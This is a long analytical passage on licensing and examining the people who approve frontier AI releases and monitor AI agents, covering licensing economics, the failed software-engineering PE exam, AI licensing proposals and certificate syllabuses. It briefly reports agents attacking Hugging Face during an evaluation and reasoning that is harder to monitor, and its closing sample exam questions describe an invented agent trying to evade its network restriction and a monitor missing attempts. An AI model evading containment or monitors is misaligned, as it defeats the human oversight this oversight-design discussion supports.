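Supervisors are harder to study than advisers because they have to be judged partly by other people's conduct. A principal may oversee twenty representatives, and a scandal among them could result from poor supervision, bad luck or a colleague's earlier hiring decision. Twenty representatives under one supervisor also provide much less evidence about supervision than twenty under different supervisors.

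The adviser study did not test the Series 24. FINRA decided to change the balance of questions in that exam, so a similar study might compare teams in the same firm whose supervisors passed before the change with teams whose supervisors passed after it. This would show whether the content of a supervisor's exam affects the conduct of their staff, which is closer to what an AI company would want to know about its shift supervisors.

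### What it costs to keep people out

Many economists are sceptical of licensing even when an exam measures something real. A compulsory exam reduces the number of people who can do the work, which lets those already licensed charge more. If an exam cuts the supply of a service by 10%, and each 1% rise in price reduces demand by 0.5%, the price has to rise by about 20% for demand to fall to the new level of supply, and some customers will go without the service. Critics add that research on licensed occupations has often found little measurable improvement in quality.

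People who already hold a licence also have an incentive to make the exam harder than the job requires, especially if they write it. In AI, most of the experts who could write an exam work for a few established companies. A new company might have to hire its release approver from one of those companies, or persuade a panel of its competitors' employees that its candidate was good enough.

The British regime is a small example of how vetting can discourage entrants even without an exam. Several firms told the Treasury that the rules on individual accountability deter foreign candidates for senior posts, particularly Americans. The firms had a motive to say so, because the government was considering lighter rules. But the claim is believable, because a candidate who can earn a similar salary in New York has little reason to accept the extra personal risk in London. Outsiders can't easily tell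 whether the rules deter careless candidates or just those with the best alternatives.

The reply is strongest when errors harm people who never chose to buy the service. Someone who hires a bad decorator suffers most of the consequences and can hire a better one next time, but people whose computers are attacked with the help of an AI model may never have dealt with its developer. The developer therefore has too little reason to pay for competence that mostly protects others.

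Suppose a better-qualified approver would cost a company £1 million more a year and reduce the expected harm from its models by £5 million, of which the company would bear 10%. The company would gain only £500,000, so it would not pay the £1 million, although society as a whole would be £4 million better off if it did. Making the company liable for all of the harm would correct this, except in the worst cases, where it could not afford the damages.

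An exam for release approvers would also have little effect on prices, because there are too few approvers for their salaries to affect what customers pay for AI. The more serious drawbacks would be a delayed release when the only certified person was unavailable, and fewer executives to choose from. There are more operators, so an exam for them would be closer to the economists' usual case. A shortage of certified operators could leave a company with too few people to watch its models.

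Competence is more valuable when third parties could be harmed, but an exam is useful only if competent people are more likely to pass it. In the example, the exam would be worthwhile only if the approvers who passed reduced expected harm by more than £1 million a year compared with those the company would otherwise have appointed. A regulator could not estimate that reduction from the adviser study, which measured misconduct, because a release approver can follow every rule and still misjudge a model.

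## Licensing software engineers and the proposal to license AI engineers

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether their field has enough settled knowledge to base an exam on. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license them, and a national exam followed in 2013. Hardly anyone took it, and the examiners gave it for the last time in April 2019. Several authors now want to license the people who build, approve or use AI systems, and their proposals would face some of the same obstacles.

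### What Texas needed

Most American states license engineers under a single title, Professional Engineer, whatever their branch. Texas had no software exam, so at first it licensed software engineers on experience alone. It ended that route in 2006, and from then until 2013 they had to pass another branch's exam, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

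The Texas licensing board had asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what a software exam should require. The two societies had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, with joint projects on a curriculum, a code of ethics and a body of knowledge.

The request divided them. In May 1999 ACM's council resolved that it was too early to license software engineers and that licences would not make software more reliable, although it still wanted a core body of knowledge. In June 2000 ACM left the joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licensing. *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002) gives two reasons for ACM's opposition. Software engineers could legally get a licence only by passing the general engineering exams, which test subjects such as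 fluid mechanics. People would also take a licence as an authoritative assurance that its holder could produce consistently reliable software, and ACM thought the field was too immature to give one.

The second reason requires a licence to guarantee a lot. A surgeon's licence shows that the surgeon has met a minimum standard, but it doesn't guarantee that the patient will recover.

The work on a body of knowledge led to the IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*. The committee behind it deliberately left out knowledge specific to safety-critical software, such as how to build systems that must respond in real time. A state that licenses engineers in order to protect the public would most want to test that knowledge.

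### Knight and Leveson's objections

Knight and Leveson (2002) report the conclusions of a task force they chaired for ACM in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* Its members included a specialist in certifying aircraft software and a vice president of a company that makes implantable medical devices. The task force concluded unanimously that a Professional Engineer license for people who work on safety-critical software would be impractical and would not protect the public.

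Some of Knight and Leveson's objections concern the exams of the time. Every candidate had to pass an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals. The morning session covered chemistry, statics, thermodynamics and other subjects that most computer scientists never study. The afternoon session offered separate papers for particular branches of engineering, but a branch needed 100 accredited university departments to get its own paper. They knew of no accredited undergraduate degree in software engineering in the country.

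Other objections could also apply to an AI exam. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam paper, which is too slow for computing. Most states granted licences for life, so someone who graduated in 1970 might have learned nothing since. The examiners had also dropped every question that needed judgement to mark, because candidates who lost marks on them had brought legal challenges. Knight and Leveson doubted that multiple-choice questions could test skill in safety-critical software. If an exam asked release approvers to criticise a safety case, markers would need to use judgement, so the exam would face the same legal risk.

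Their objection about exemptions applied whatever the exam was like. Nearly every state let company employees practise engineering without a licence, and companies wrote almost all safety-critical software. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers have more use for one because state agencies must approve the designs of many roads and buildings. Only the person who authorises a design for submission needs the licence, however many people worked on it.

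Civil engineering therefore has a system that requires a license of the person who approves the work but not of most of the team. This system depends on an agency that receives the drawings and can reject any that lack a licensed engineer's approval. Frontier developers in the United States submit their models to the government voluntarily, so no official can reject a model because the person who approved it is unlicensed.

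Parnas (2002) disagreed with ACM. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, he pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in aircraft, medical devices and factories. He concluded that the conditions that justify licensing other professions applied just as much to software development.

### Why the exam failed

NCEES, the national body that writes engineering exams for the states, approved the development of a licensing exam for software engineers after ten state boards sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The next step was a study of what software engineers do and know, in effect a job analysis. NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies developed the exam.

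The software engineering licensing exam attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings, according to NCEES's announcement that it would end the exam. Only 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, according to NSPE, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in total over two consecutive sittings.

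Three causes could explain these numbers: the dispute over the exam's content, the lack of a legal requirement and the exam papers on general engineering. The examiners wrote an exam despite the dispute. The exam may have been poor as a result, but 81 candidates are too few to show whether those who passed wrote safer software.

The general engineering papers probably put people off. A chemical engineer learns thermodynamics and fluid mechanics at university anyway, whereas a programmer would have to study them specially. Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, said that people who don't take the fundamentals exam are unlikely to go on to the professional one.

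But removing those papers would not have been enough. According to Knight and Leveson, earlier voluntary certificates for software professionals were also largely ignored, even though a certificate doesn't have to include general engineering. Miller also said it was hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards weren't regulating the profession. The main problem therefore seems to have been the lack of a legal requirement.

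Legislation could fix that for AI, but an exam for release approvers would still have few candidates. If ten companies each had five approvers who served for five years, about ten new people would need the exam each year. Two years of annual sittings would attract about 20 candidates in total, well below the number that triggers an NCEES review. The examiners would need public money or high fees, and they would have few people on whom to test their questions beforehand.

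### Four proposals for AI

Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. NSPE's position statement on AI covers a wider group. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes creating a profession of "AI Architects" who would sign off systems. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on an online forum, would license users.

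| Proposal | Who needs a licence | What they must show | Discipline | Treatment of approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI | Training and competence, as a federal board decides | A professional tribunal can suspend or revoke | Same licence, but responsible for the whole product |
| NSPE | People who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety | The same standards as Professional Engineers | State boards, if existing law applies | Same as everyone else |
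| NiFhaolain and colleagues | AI Architects | Qualifications that a regulatory body sets | The regulatory body, usually with a court, can strike them off | Only they need the licence |
| *The AI Driver's Licence* | Users of high-risk systems | An online course and test | Governments penalise violations | No separate rule |

Sharma suggests that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should be responsible for all of it, from the choice of training data to attempts to break the model's safeguards. Sharma bases this on the 1981 collapse of a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part that another engineer was managing, and had assumed that the other engineer would catch any mistake. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the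 final design is responsible for the whole design.

*Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) proposes licensing AI engineers. This would make the approver's job riskier without making the exam harder, and Sharma leaves it to the licensing body to decide whether to have an exam. The responsible person would be an engineer, so a company whose chief executive approves releases might also need a licensed engineer's signature.

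The proposal exempts research. Sharma compares people who explore AI in laboratories with physicians who study new treatments but don't treat patients. For frontier models this exemption could be a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, not while serving customers. The licensing board would decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering, so it is unclear whether the staff who ran that evaluation would have needed a licence.

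NSPE's statement is also unclear about whether licensure would cover people who "deploy" AI systems. Its opening sentence includes them, but the paragraph on licensure omits them and adds people who "consult". A release approver would probably count as someone who oversees a system. NSPE also wants other technical staff to meet the same ethical standards, so that the whole team puts public safety first.

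The statement doesn't describe an exam for AI engineers. Knight and Leveson describe a system in which NSPE's model law required an accredited four-year degree, the fundamentals exam, four years' experience and a professional exam. If states applied those requirements unchanged, AI engineers would face the thermodynamics questions that software engineers avoided. NSPE could prevent this by supporting a separate route to a license, but somebody would have to write the exam for it.

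NiFhaolain and colleagues' proposal comes closest to licensing the people who approve releases. It would legally require an AI Architect to sign off certain systems at several points in development and deployment, and again after substantive changes. The architect would check that the team had examined its data properly and followed good practice, and would take responsibility for explanations of how the model reaches its decisions. Other computer scientists would not need a licence.

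To support the idea, they looked at Ireland's 229 regulated professions and found that 69 must carry insurance against claims for professional mistakes. All 69 can harm people's health, safety or rights, and so can AI. This potential for harm is a good reason to make somebody insurable and accountable, but it doesn't show that an exam could identify a competent architect. Insurers would also struggle to price the worst outcomes that frontier developers plan for, because they have no comparable past claims.

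*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes a much less demanding licence. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would enforce the rules. Getting a licence would take 5 to 12 hours, and it would be permanent unless new models created risks that called for more training.

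According to the proposal, the cheapest and most convenient licences will probably be the most successful, which is an advantage. But if several organisations issue the same licence, the one with the easiest test will attract the most customers, so audits would have to stop the test from becoming a formality. A well-run course of that length could teach a user to recognise misuse, but it would not prepare an operator to clear an alert in half an hour.

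*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests separate licences for the data centre, the developer and the deployment of each model, instead of examinations for individuals. The government would need the expertise to judge the evidence, regardless of who at the company signed for it.

Liang and McMeekin (2024), in *Developing a Team-Based Regulatory Framework for Mobility Engineering Professionals*, propose certifying whole teams that work on autonomous vehicles. They found no licensing exam dedicated to that field. Traditional engineers on the team would hold individual licences. Some of their colleagues would cover data and AI, and others would cover ethics, law and communication. The team would present its approach to a regulatory body, which would inspect and evaluate it before deciding whether to certify the team.

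Assessing a release committee as a group suits it better than an exam that each member takes alone, because assessors could see whether the specialists' work fits together. Liang and McMeekin worked out the required knowledge partly from university courses and job advertisements. An AI company could study its operators this way, but there are so few release approvers that the company would have to work out what they need to know from interviews and past decisions.

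### Must the knowledge come first?

ACM wanted the profession to establish what it knew before any state issued licences. But Sharma thinks the lack of standards is a reason to license people, because a profession that must discipline its members has to agree on what counts as bad practice.

Sharma's history of the professions partly supports ACM's position. By her account, most fields began with university programmes that taught similar material, then formed professional associations, and introduced compulsory licences last. AI has university programmes, but she notes that very few require courses in safety, security or ethics.

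Her best evidence for acting early comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients or predicting their outcomes, and some put them into hospitals within weeks. A review of 62 models for chest scans found none fit for clinical use, and researchers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools. A licensing exam could test whether candidates make those errors, even without a complete theory of AI.

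Knight and Leveson, by contrast, expected an exam of minimal competence to have little effect on safety-critical software. Both views could be right. The teams behind the pandemic tools may have lacked basic skills that staff at frontier companies already have, in which case a basic exam would improve the weakest products but do little for the strongest models.

### A small workforce in a fast field

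In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that he has "mixed feelings" about Sharma's proposal. He sees its appeal but doubts that it is feasible, and readers gave several reasons for doubt in the comments. One pointed out that doctors and lawyers are spread fairly evenly across the country, deal with the public and regulate themselves in states where members tend to know one another. AI designers, by contrast, work in a few places, seldom meet the people they affect and often have reasons to work in secret.

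So few people approve releases at the frontier companies that a regulator could easily list them all, but a disciplinary tribunal would struggle to find members who were neither colleagues nor competitors of the accused. Sharma suggests appointing members of the public to the licensing board and giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission. Accounting already has a similar arrangement, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the profession's standards.

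Another reader argued that licensing works once a field has slowed down and agrees on best practice, and that until then examiners would test skills people no longer use. Sharma replies that engineers can update their standards faster than legislators can. Yet her model for a thorough professional standard is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. OpenAI's safety framework, by contrast, needed rewriting about sixteen months after its second version came out. The profession would have to keep AI standards much shorter than the manual or revise them piece by piece.

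A third reader asked how anyone could enforce a licence when people can download a model from abroad and run it themselves. This is a serious problem for licensing users or the builders of small models. It is less of a problem for licensing the people who approve frontier models, because they work at a few large companies that the authorities can find.

### Capture by established companies

Several of Schneier's readers feared a "closed shop", in which insiders limit the supply of labour and raise prices. Sharma accepts that this happens and names three forms of it: professionals lower the standard they must meet, fail to punish colleagues, or keep newcomers out. To counter the last, she recommends a board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising AI engineers, and antitrust action against boards that restrict competition.

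She also argues that licensing individuals would weaken the dominant companies, because engineers could take their licences with them and found competitors. Licensing companies or models would instead favour the companies that already hold licences. Her argument is sound for staff, but a licence doesn't supply the computing power that a frontier model needs. The argument also assumes that competence transfers between employers, whereas a reactor operator's licence covers only one plant.

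Engineers who no longer practise could follow the technical arguments, but some might still own shares in their former employers. The law could bar them from the board until they had sold those shares.

### Courts and the Constitution

The American Constitution may limit what a licensing law can cover. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider regulation of AI itself. They expect courts to allow a requirement that the government approve models before release, even if the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers some of the software. Secrecy rules for research would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

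Daniel Bernstein's case is closer to the licensing of people. In the 1990s he developed an encryption algorithm as an academic project, and export law required a licence for it. He argued that the requirement restricted his speech, and a district court agreed. The appeal court did not extend protection to object code, which communicates with a machine instead of with people. The case set no binding precedent.

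A law that required a licence to write or publish AI research could face the same challenge, though Sharma's exemption for research would avoid much of it. Requiring a licence to approve a commercial release seems easier to defend, since it restricts a business decision. That defence would be less certain if the company released the model by publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces, although Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them.

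Revoking a personal licence would take away the holder's livelihood, so the holder could demand a fair procedure. The medical boards that Sharma uses as a model hold formal hearings and allow appeals. That protects the accused, but an incompetent approver might continue to sign off models during the case unless the board could suspend the licence in the meantime.

Knight and Leveson noted that American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensing would expose engineers to such claims, and jurors and insurance companies could then decide what good engineering is. An insurer might, for example, discourage a practice that an engineer considers necessary for safety.

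Sharma sees the threat of malpractice suits as an incentive to take care. In her account, courts would use expert witnesses to establish the profession's customs, judge a licensed engineer by them, and protect a minority view that responsible experts support. This works only if the profession has such customs. If a court had to decide whether someone should have released a frontier model in 2026, it would find experts who disagreed about how to judge the decision as well as about the answer.

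### Employers who overrule licensed staff

A licence could help staff refuse a dangerous instruction. Sharma compares this to medicine, where a hospital cannot make a physician see twice as many patients if that would mean careless treatment. An AI engineer could likewise cite the profession's rules to oppose a rushed launch. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' insurance, which would give managers a financial reason not to pressure them into malpractice.

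NiFhaolain and colleagues would go further and protect AI Architects from dismissal for carrying out their professional duties. Those duties would take precedence over the employer's wishes, as the duties of in-house solicitors do.

For the selfish Qualified Person in the earlier example, the protection would have to work in more than 70% of cases to make refusing cheaper than signing. Signing for a doubtful batch of medicine had an expected cost of 1.8 months' pay, while refusing cost six months' income. If the law fully compensates dismissed certifiers with probability *q*, refusing costs 6(1 − *q*) months' income on average, which is less than 1.8 only when *q* is above 0.7.

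A company can also punish a refusal in ways that are hard to challenge in court, such as a smaller bonus or a slower promotion. Like a manufacturer with several Qualified Persons, it could turn to a more compliant architect. The law could make this harder by requiring a second architect to read the first one's refusal and answer it in writing.

Protection from dismissal would help least when the licence holder who signs is the chief executive, who has no manager to resist.

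## What an AI safety exam could and could not test

Software engineers mostly ignored the licensing exam written for them, but several organisations already sell certificates in AI governance, auditing and security. The syllabuses for these certificates are a guide to what examiners currently think they can test about AI, but they leave out most of what a release approver at a frontier company has to decide.

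### Certificates already on sale

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, certifies people who govern AI inside organisations. ISACA, an association of IT audit, security and risk professionals, has one certificate for auditors and another for security managers. The Cloud Security Alliance, which develops security standards for cloud computing, issues the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate (TAISE) with Northeastern University.

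| Certificate | Intended for | Needed beforehand | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP's AIGP | AI governance staff | No earlier credential listed | Foundations, law and standards, governing development, governing deployment |
| ISACA's AAIA | Experienced auditors | An auditing or accounting credential | Governance and risk (33%), operations (46%), auditing tools (21%) |
| ISACA's AAISM | Security managers | A security credential (CISM or CISSP) | Governance, risk management, technologies and controls |
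| TAISE | Anyone responsible for AI at work | Nothing | Ten modules, from an introduction to AI to data privacy |

The three-hour AIGP exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, including case studies, and no essays, according to IAPP's *Certified AI Governance Professional* (2026). IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. Certificate holders must then earn 20 credits of continuing education a year.

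The AAIA exam gives candidates two and a half hours to answer 90 questions. ISACA reports results on a scale from 200 to 800 and sets the pass mark at 450, which doesn't translate directly into a percentage of correct answers. Because only the total counts, an auditor can make up for weak answers on auditing tools with strong ones on governance. The senior reactor exam, in contrast, has a separate minimum for the supervisor's questions.

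TAISE is the only one of the four with "safety" in its name. Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* describes an exam of 60 questions, six from each module, with a pass mark of 80%. One module introduces AI security and safety, and a candidate could get all six of its questions wrong and still pass with 90% by answering the rest correctly. *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) describes the exam as "online, open-book, and unproctored", so a candidate could also ask an AI model for the answers.

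Most of the material concerns organisations that buy or adopt AI. The 23 tasks in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* include evaluating vendors, checking who owns each AI risk and analysing AI's impact on the workforce. One question in ISACA's *Free AAIA Practice Quiz* is about how generative adversarial networks, pairs of models trained against each other, learn to produce realistic data. A candidate could answer it without knowing anything about the agents that frontier companies now test.

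Of the four certificates, AIGP is the closest to a release approver's work. Its outline covers how to govern a system's release, monitoring and maintenance, and evaluate the risks that bear on the decision to deploy it. But none of the four published outlines has a heading for safety cases, evaluations of dangerous capabilities or the containment of agents during testing. An approver could hold all four certificates, and have a useful background in governance and security, without ever having read an alignment evaluation.

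IAPP argues that AI governance needs a standard body of knowledge and recognised credentials soon, and that waiting for new laws would "inexcusably delay" protections. It points to its own field, privacy, where demand for professionals grew far faster than it had expected once regulators began requiring organisations to appoint qualified people, and there were too few to hire. IAPP sells the certificates it recommends, but its account of the shortage is plausible. It also says that privacy had "decades of consensus on common principles" before that growth. AI governance may be able to borrow some of those principles, but there is less to borrow for deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

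### What a certifier must do

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation bodies check organisations that certify people against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17024. The third edition came out in March 2026. IAS (2026), an accreditation body, has told the certifiers it accredits that they must comply with it, under a 36-month transition set by an international association.

The ISO/IEC standard *Conformity assessment* (2026) defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. Every certificate needs a scheme, which is a set of rules giving the criteria for competence and the method of assessing it. Every certificate also has a scope, which is the specific jobs, roles or functions that the holder can perform competently. A certificate for "AI safety" in general would have trouble meeting that definition of scope, and "reviewing alerts from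 agents in training" would be a much better choice.

A certification scheme starts with a job analysis. According to *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a guide to the standard's previous edition by Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, the analysis must also identify any prerequisites, confirm the exam's content and set how often people must recertify.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of the new edition whose final wording may differ, also requires the certifier to be impartial and to make its own decisions about who passes. The certifier can be a defined part of a larger legal entity, so a unit inside an AI company could apply to certify the company's own staff, but it would have to show that it could fail a senior executive. An outside certifier that used AI would have to document how it managed any risk of bias. That would be difficult if it marked an approver's answers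 with a model that the approver had released.

The draft also distinguishes two properties of a good exam. Validity is evidence that an exam measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is how consistent scores are across times, places, exam versions and examiners. For example, a spelling test for people who approve model releases would be highly reliable, but it would not be valid because spelling has no bearing on whether they are competent to approve a release.

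Accreditation therefore shows that a certifier follows a sound process, but that process can only be as good as the experts' knowledge of the job. Not all of these certificates are accredited. ISACA's 2025 guide lists four of its older credentials as accredited under the standard, but not AAIA. The standard also states that certification will not suit every post and gives public services and official or governmental operations as possible exceptions, which could include the officials who review frontier models.

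### Four groups of knowledge

Whether AI safety has enough settled knowledge for an exam depends on what the exam covers. The knowledge a candidate might need can be sorted into four groups: settled, company-specific, fast-changing and disputed.

Statistics is largely settled. A candidate should know that 200 failures in 200 independent attempts at a dangerous task don't prove that a model's success rate is zero. A model with a success rate of 1.5% would still fail all 200 attempts about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰), so the result rules out high rates much more convincingly than low ones. How to read an evaluation is also fairly settled, including the difference between a model that cannot do something and one that did not do it in the test. So are the basics of incident procedure, such as preserving the logs before changing the system. The law is also settled where it states plainly what a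 company must report and when, although legislators can change it.

Questions about a company's own procedures also have exact answers. An exam could ask who can stop a training run, how long an operator has to clear an alert before the run stops automatically, or who at Anthropic must approve a Risk Report that relies on an argument about competitors. An operator who doesn't know the local answers could lose vital minutes, so employers have good reason to test this knowledge. But a candidate who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI has to learn new answers, so this material is unsuitable for a national exam.

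Much of what an approver reads goes out of date quickly. A benchmark can be a good measure of coding ability in January and a poor one by spring, because models have been trained on the answers or because they all score near the top.

Well-informed researchers give very different answers to some questions, such as how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI system. Marking one answer correct would test whether candidates agreed with the examiner. An examiner could still fairly ask candidates to give the best argument against their own view, or to name evidence that should change it.

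An examiner who wants agreed material could begin with the International AI Safety Report 2026. Ziosi and colleagues cite it as an effort to map the existing consensus on risks and practices, and for the claim that frontier AI poses significant safety risks. That much agreement is enough for a question about which risks a developer should test for, but not for one about how likely the worst outcomes are.

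The prospects for an exam look better than the phrase "no stable consensus" suggests, because Ziosi and colleagues attribute only some open problems to a lack of scientific or technical agreement among experts. In others, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or experts agree on what to do but organisations do it badly. An exam can do a great deal about bad implementation. For example, Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a system. An examiner could describe a new coding agent, ask for such a list and deduct marks for obvious omissions. The examiner could not claim that any list was complete, since methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems are still immature.

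They also warn against assuming that an area with few recorded problems is well developed, because researchers may not have explored it enough to find them. Exam writers could easily make that mistake. If nobody has published a disagreement about how to supervise hundreds of cooperating agents, exam writers might treat the first plausible textbook chapter on it as settled knowledge.

### How quickly answers expire

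In February 2026 OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix real software bugs. In July it withdrew its recommendation of a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The correct answer to an exam question about which of the two OpenAI considered a sound measure of coding ability would have changed twice within a year.

METR, one of the independent assessors that OpenAI later engaged, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It considers results above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. A candidate comparing a model at 17 hours with one at 20 should therefore answer that the measurements can't distinguish them. That answer may become wrong when METR introduces longer tasks. OpenAI also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. Operators who had learned to check that reasoning first for signs of trouble would have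 had to relearn part of their job.

If a share *d* of an exam's valid questions expires each year, the share still valid after *t* years is (1 − *d*)*ᵗ*. Suppose a company writes 100 questions about frontier evaluations, and each year 30% of those still valid expire. After one year 70 are still valid, after two years 49, and after three years 34. If an approver passes the exam when it is new and is next tested two years later, about half of the original questions will be out of date by then.

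The nearest real figure is much lower. IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* puts the usual revision at about 10–15% of each version of an exam per year. If all the revised questions had expired, between 61% and 73% of the original questions would remain after three years. The revision rate is only a rough stand-in for *d*, because an examiner may replace a question that too many people have seen, or unknowingly keep one that has expired.

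IAPP also keeps the rate down by choosing slow-moving material. In 2025 it removed laws and frameworks that were still emerging, content it considered too technical, and a whole part of the syllabus on ongoing issues and concerns. ISACA likewise says its exams focus on core knowledge that will remain relevant "for the foreseeable future". This is sensible for a certificate that thousands of people hold in different jobs, but the removed material would be close to the centre of a release approver's job.

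An exam with outdated answers can favour candidates who have stopped following the field. Suppose the answer key is out of date for 20 of 100 questions and the pass mark is 80%. A candidate who knows the current answer to every question scores 80 and barely passes, while one who memorised an old study guide can score 100.

Exam questions stay valid longer if they supply the facts that change. For example, an examiner could describe an invented benchmark whose answers have leaked onto the internet and ask what a high score on it shows, instead of asking whether a named benchmark is reliable. The candidate has to reason about contamination, and the right answer will be the same in five years. Such questions don't test whether the candidate has kept up with real benchmarks, so the employer would still need frequent short tests or briefings on those.

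### Setting a pass mark when the judges disagree

Before an Angoff study begins, the judges agree on a description of a candidate who is only just competent enough to do the work safely. Each judge then estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The examiners average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

The method works best when the judges picture the same candidate and agree on the answers. Suppose three judges estimate a barely competent candidate's chance of answering a question correctly at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so the question adds 0.6 of a point to the pass mark, just as it would if all three had said 0.6. An examiner who looks only at the mean won't see that one judge considers the question easy and another thinks most barely competent people would fail it.

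The judges' disagreements matter less if they cancel out across questions. The standard deviation of the three estimates is 0.3, so the standard error of their mean is 0.3/√3, or about 0.17. If the judges disagreed this much on each of 100 questions, but the strictest judge varied at random from question to question, the standard error of the pass mark would be about √100 × 0.17, or 1.7 points. If the same three judges always gave 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they would in effect be proposing pass marks of 90, 60 and 30, and the standard error would be 17 points.

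Judges in an established field can often narrow the gaps between their estimates of how likely a candidate is to answer a question correctly by discussing them. One judge may have missed a trap in the wording, or imagined a candidate with ten years' experience. In AI safety, the gap may remain because the judges disagree about which answer is right. Averaging their estimates doesn't help then, because there is no true probability of a correct answer to estimate.

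The examiners could drop every question on which the judges still disagree after discussion. The exam would then have a defensible pass mark but would lose the disputed material, much as AIGP did. Alternatively, they could keep those questions and mark the reasoning instead of the conclusion, but the judges would then have to estimate how well a barely competent person argues. Either way, publishing the spread of the judges' estimates alongside the pass mark would help employers decide how much weight to put on a narrow pass or fail.

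The choice of judges matters more when there are few to choose from. If most of the judges came from one frontier company, they might agree closely because they had all learned the same procedures. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what an approver elsewhere needs to know.

### Too few approvers to check the exam

Once an exam exists, its developers should check whether people who score well go on to do the job well. The whole industry has a few dozen release approvers, which is too few to test this statistically in any reasonable time.

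Suppose 36 approvers take the exam, and somebody later rates the quality of their decisions. The correlation between scores and ratings is 0.3, a respectable result for an exam. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.57, so the exam might be useless or might be one of the best predictors of performance that any employer has. Researchers would need about 85 approvers for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and many more if the companies appointed only the people who passed.

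Colleagues' ratings are also a problem. Actual harm would be a fairer measure, but serious harm from a release should be rare. Suppose approvers with high exam scores make a seriously bad decision in 2% of releases, and those with low scores in 4%. A study would need about 1,140 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If ten companies made 40 major releases a year between them, the study would take 57 years.

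Examiners can fall back on asking experts whether the exam's content matches the job, as the NRC does for new types of reactor. That is much better than nothing, but the experts may share a mistaken idea of what makes a good approver. If they all think approvers need deep technical knowledge, but the real cause of bad releases is unwillingness to delay a launch, they will write a technical exam and agree that it is valid.

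Operators are much easier to study. There are more of them, and each handles many alerts. A company can insert invented alerts, some harmless and some not, and record what each operator does. If an operator handles 90% of such alerts correctly in the long run, a score based on 50 of them will have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Within a year or two the company would know whether its exam predicted performance on the job, at least for the kinds of alert its staff could invent. If it didn't, the company could drop the exam and judge operators on the alerts alone.

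### Two questions on one result

A pair of questions can illustrate the difference between the two roles. Both use the same invented evaluation, in which a company ran an agent 200 times on long tasks. In four runs the agent tried to get around its network restriction, and a monitor flagged three of those attempts.

**This question is for an operator.** You are reading the log of the last run, which is still going, when you find the attempt that the monitor missed. Company procedure requires staff to stop any run in which this happens. What should you do first?

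- A. Let the run finish so that the evaluation is complete.
- B. Stop the run and make sure that the log is safe.
- C. Ask the agent why it made the attempt.
- D. Adjust the monitor and wait to see whether it flags another attempt.

The answer is B. The other options are fair distractors because a conscientious person might choose them under pressure. An operator who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated should give the same answer as one who is very worried about it. The question could be better, since it reveals that an attempt took place. In a practical version, candidates would get the raw log and have to find the attempt themselves.

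**For a release approver**
The company wants to give this model to 3,000 employees, who would use it for about 10,000 tasks a week with the same monitor in place. Improving the monitor would delay deployment by three weeks. Would you approve the deployment, and why? What conditions, if any, would you set, and what evidence would change your mind?

Four attempts are very little evidence for estimating how many the monitor would miss each week. The agent made an attempt in 2% of runs and the monitor missed a quarter of them, so a candidate might first estimate that 10,000 tasks a week would produce about 200 attempts, of which the monitor would miss about 50. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5% for the rate of attempts, and from about 19% to 99% for the share the monitor catches. Combining the extremes gives anything from almost no missed attempts to about 400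 a week. Employees' tasks may also differ from the ones in the test.

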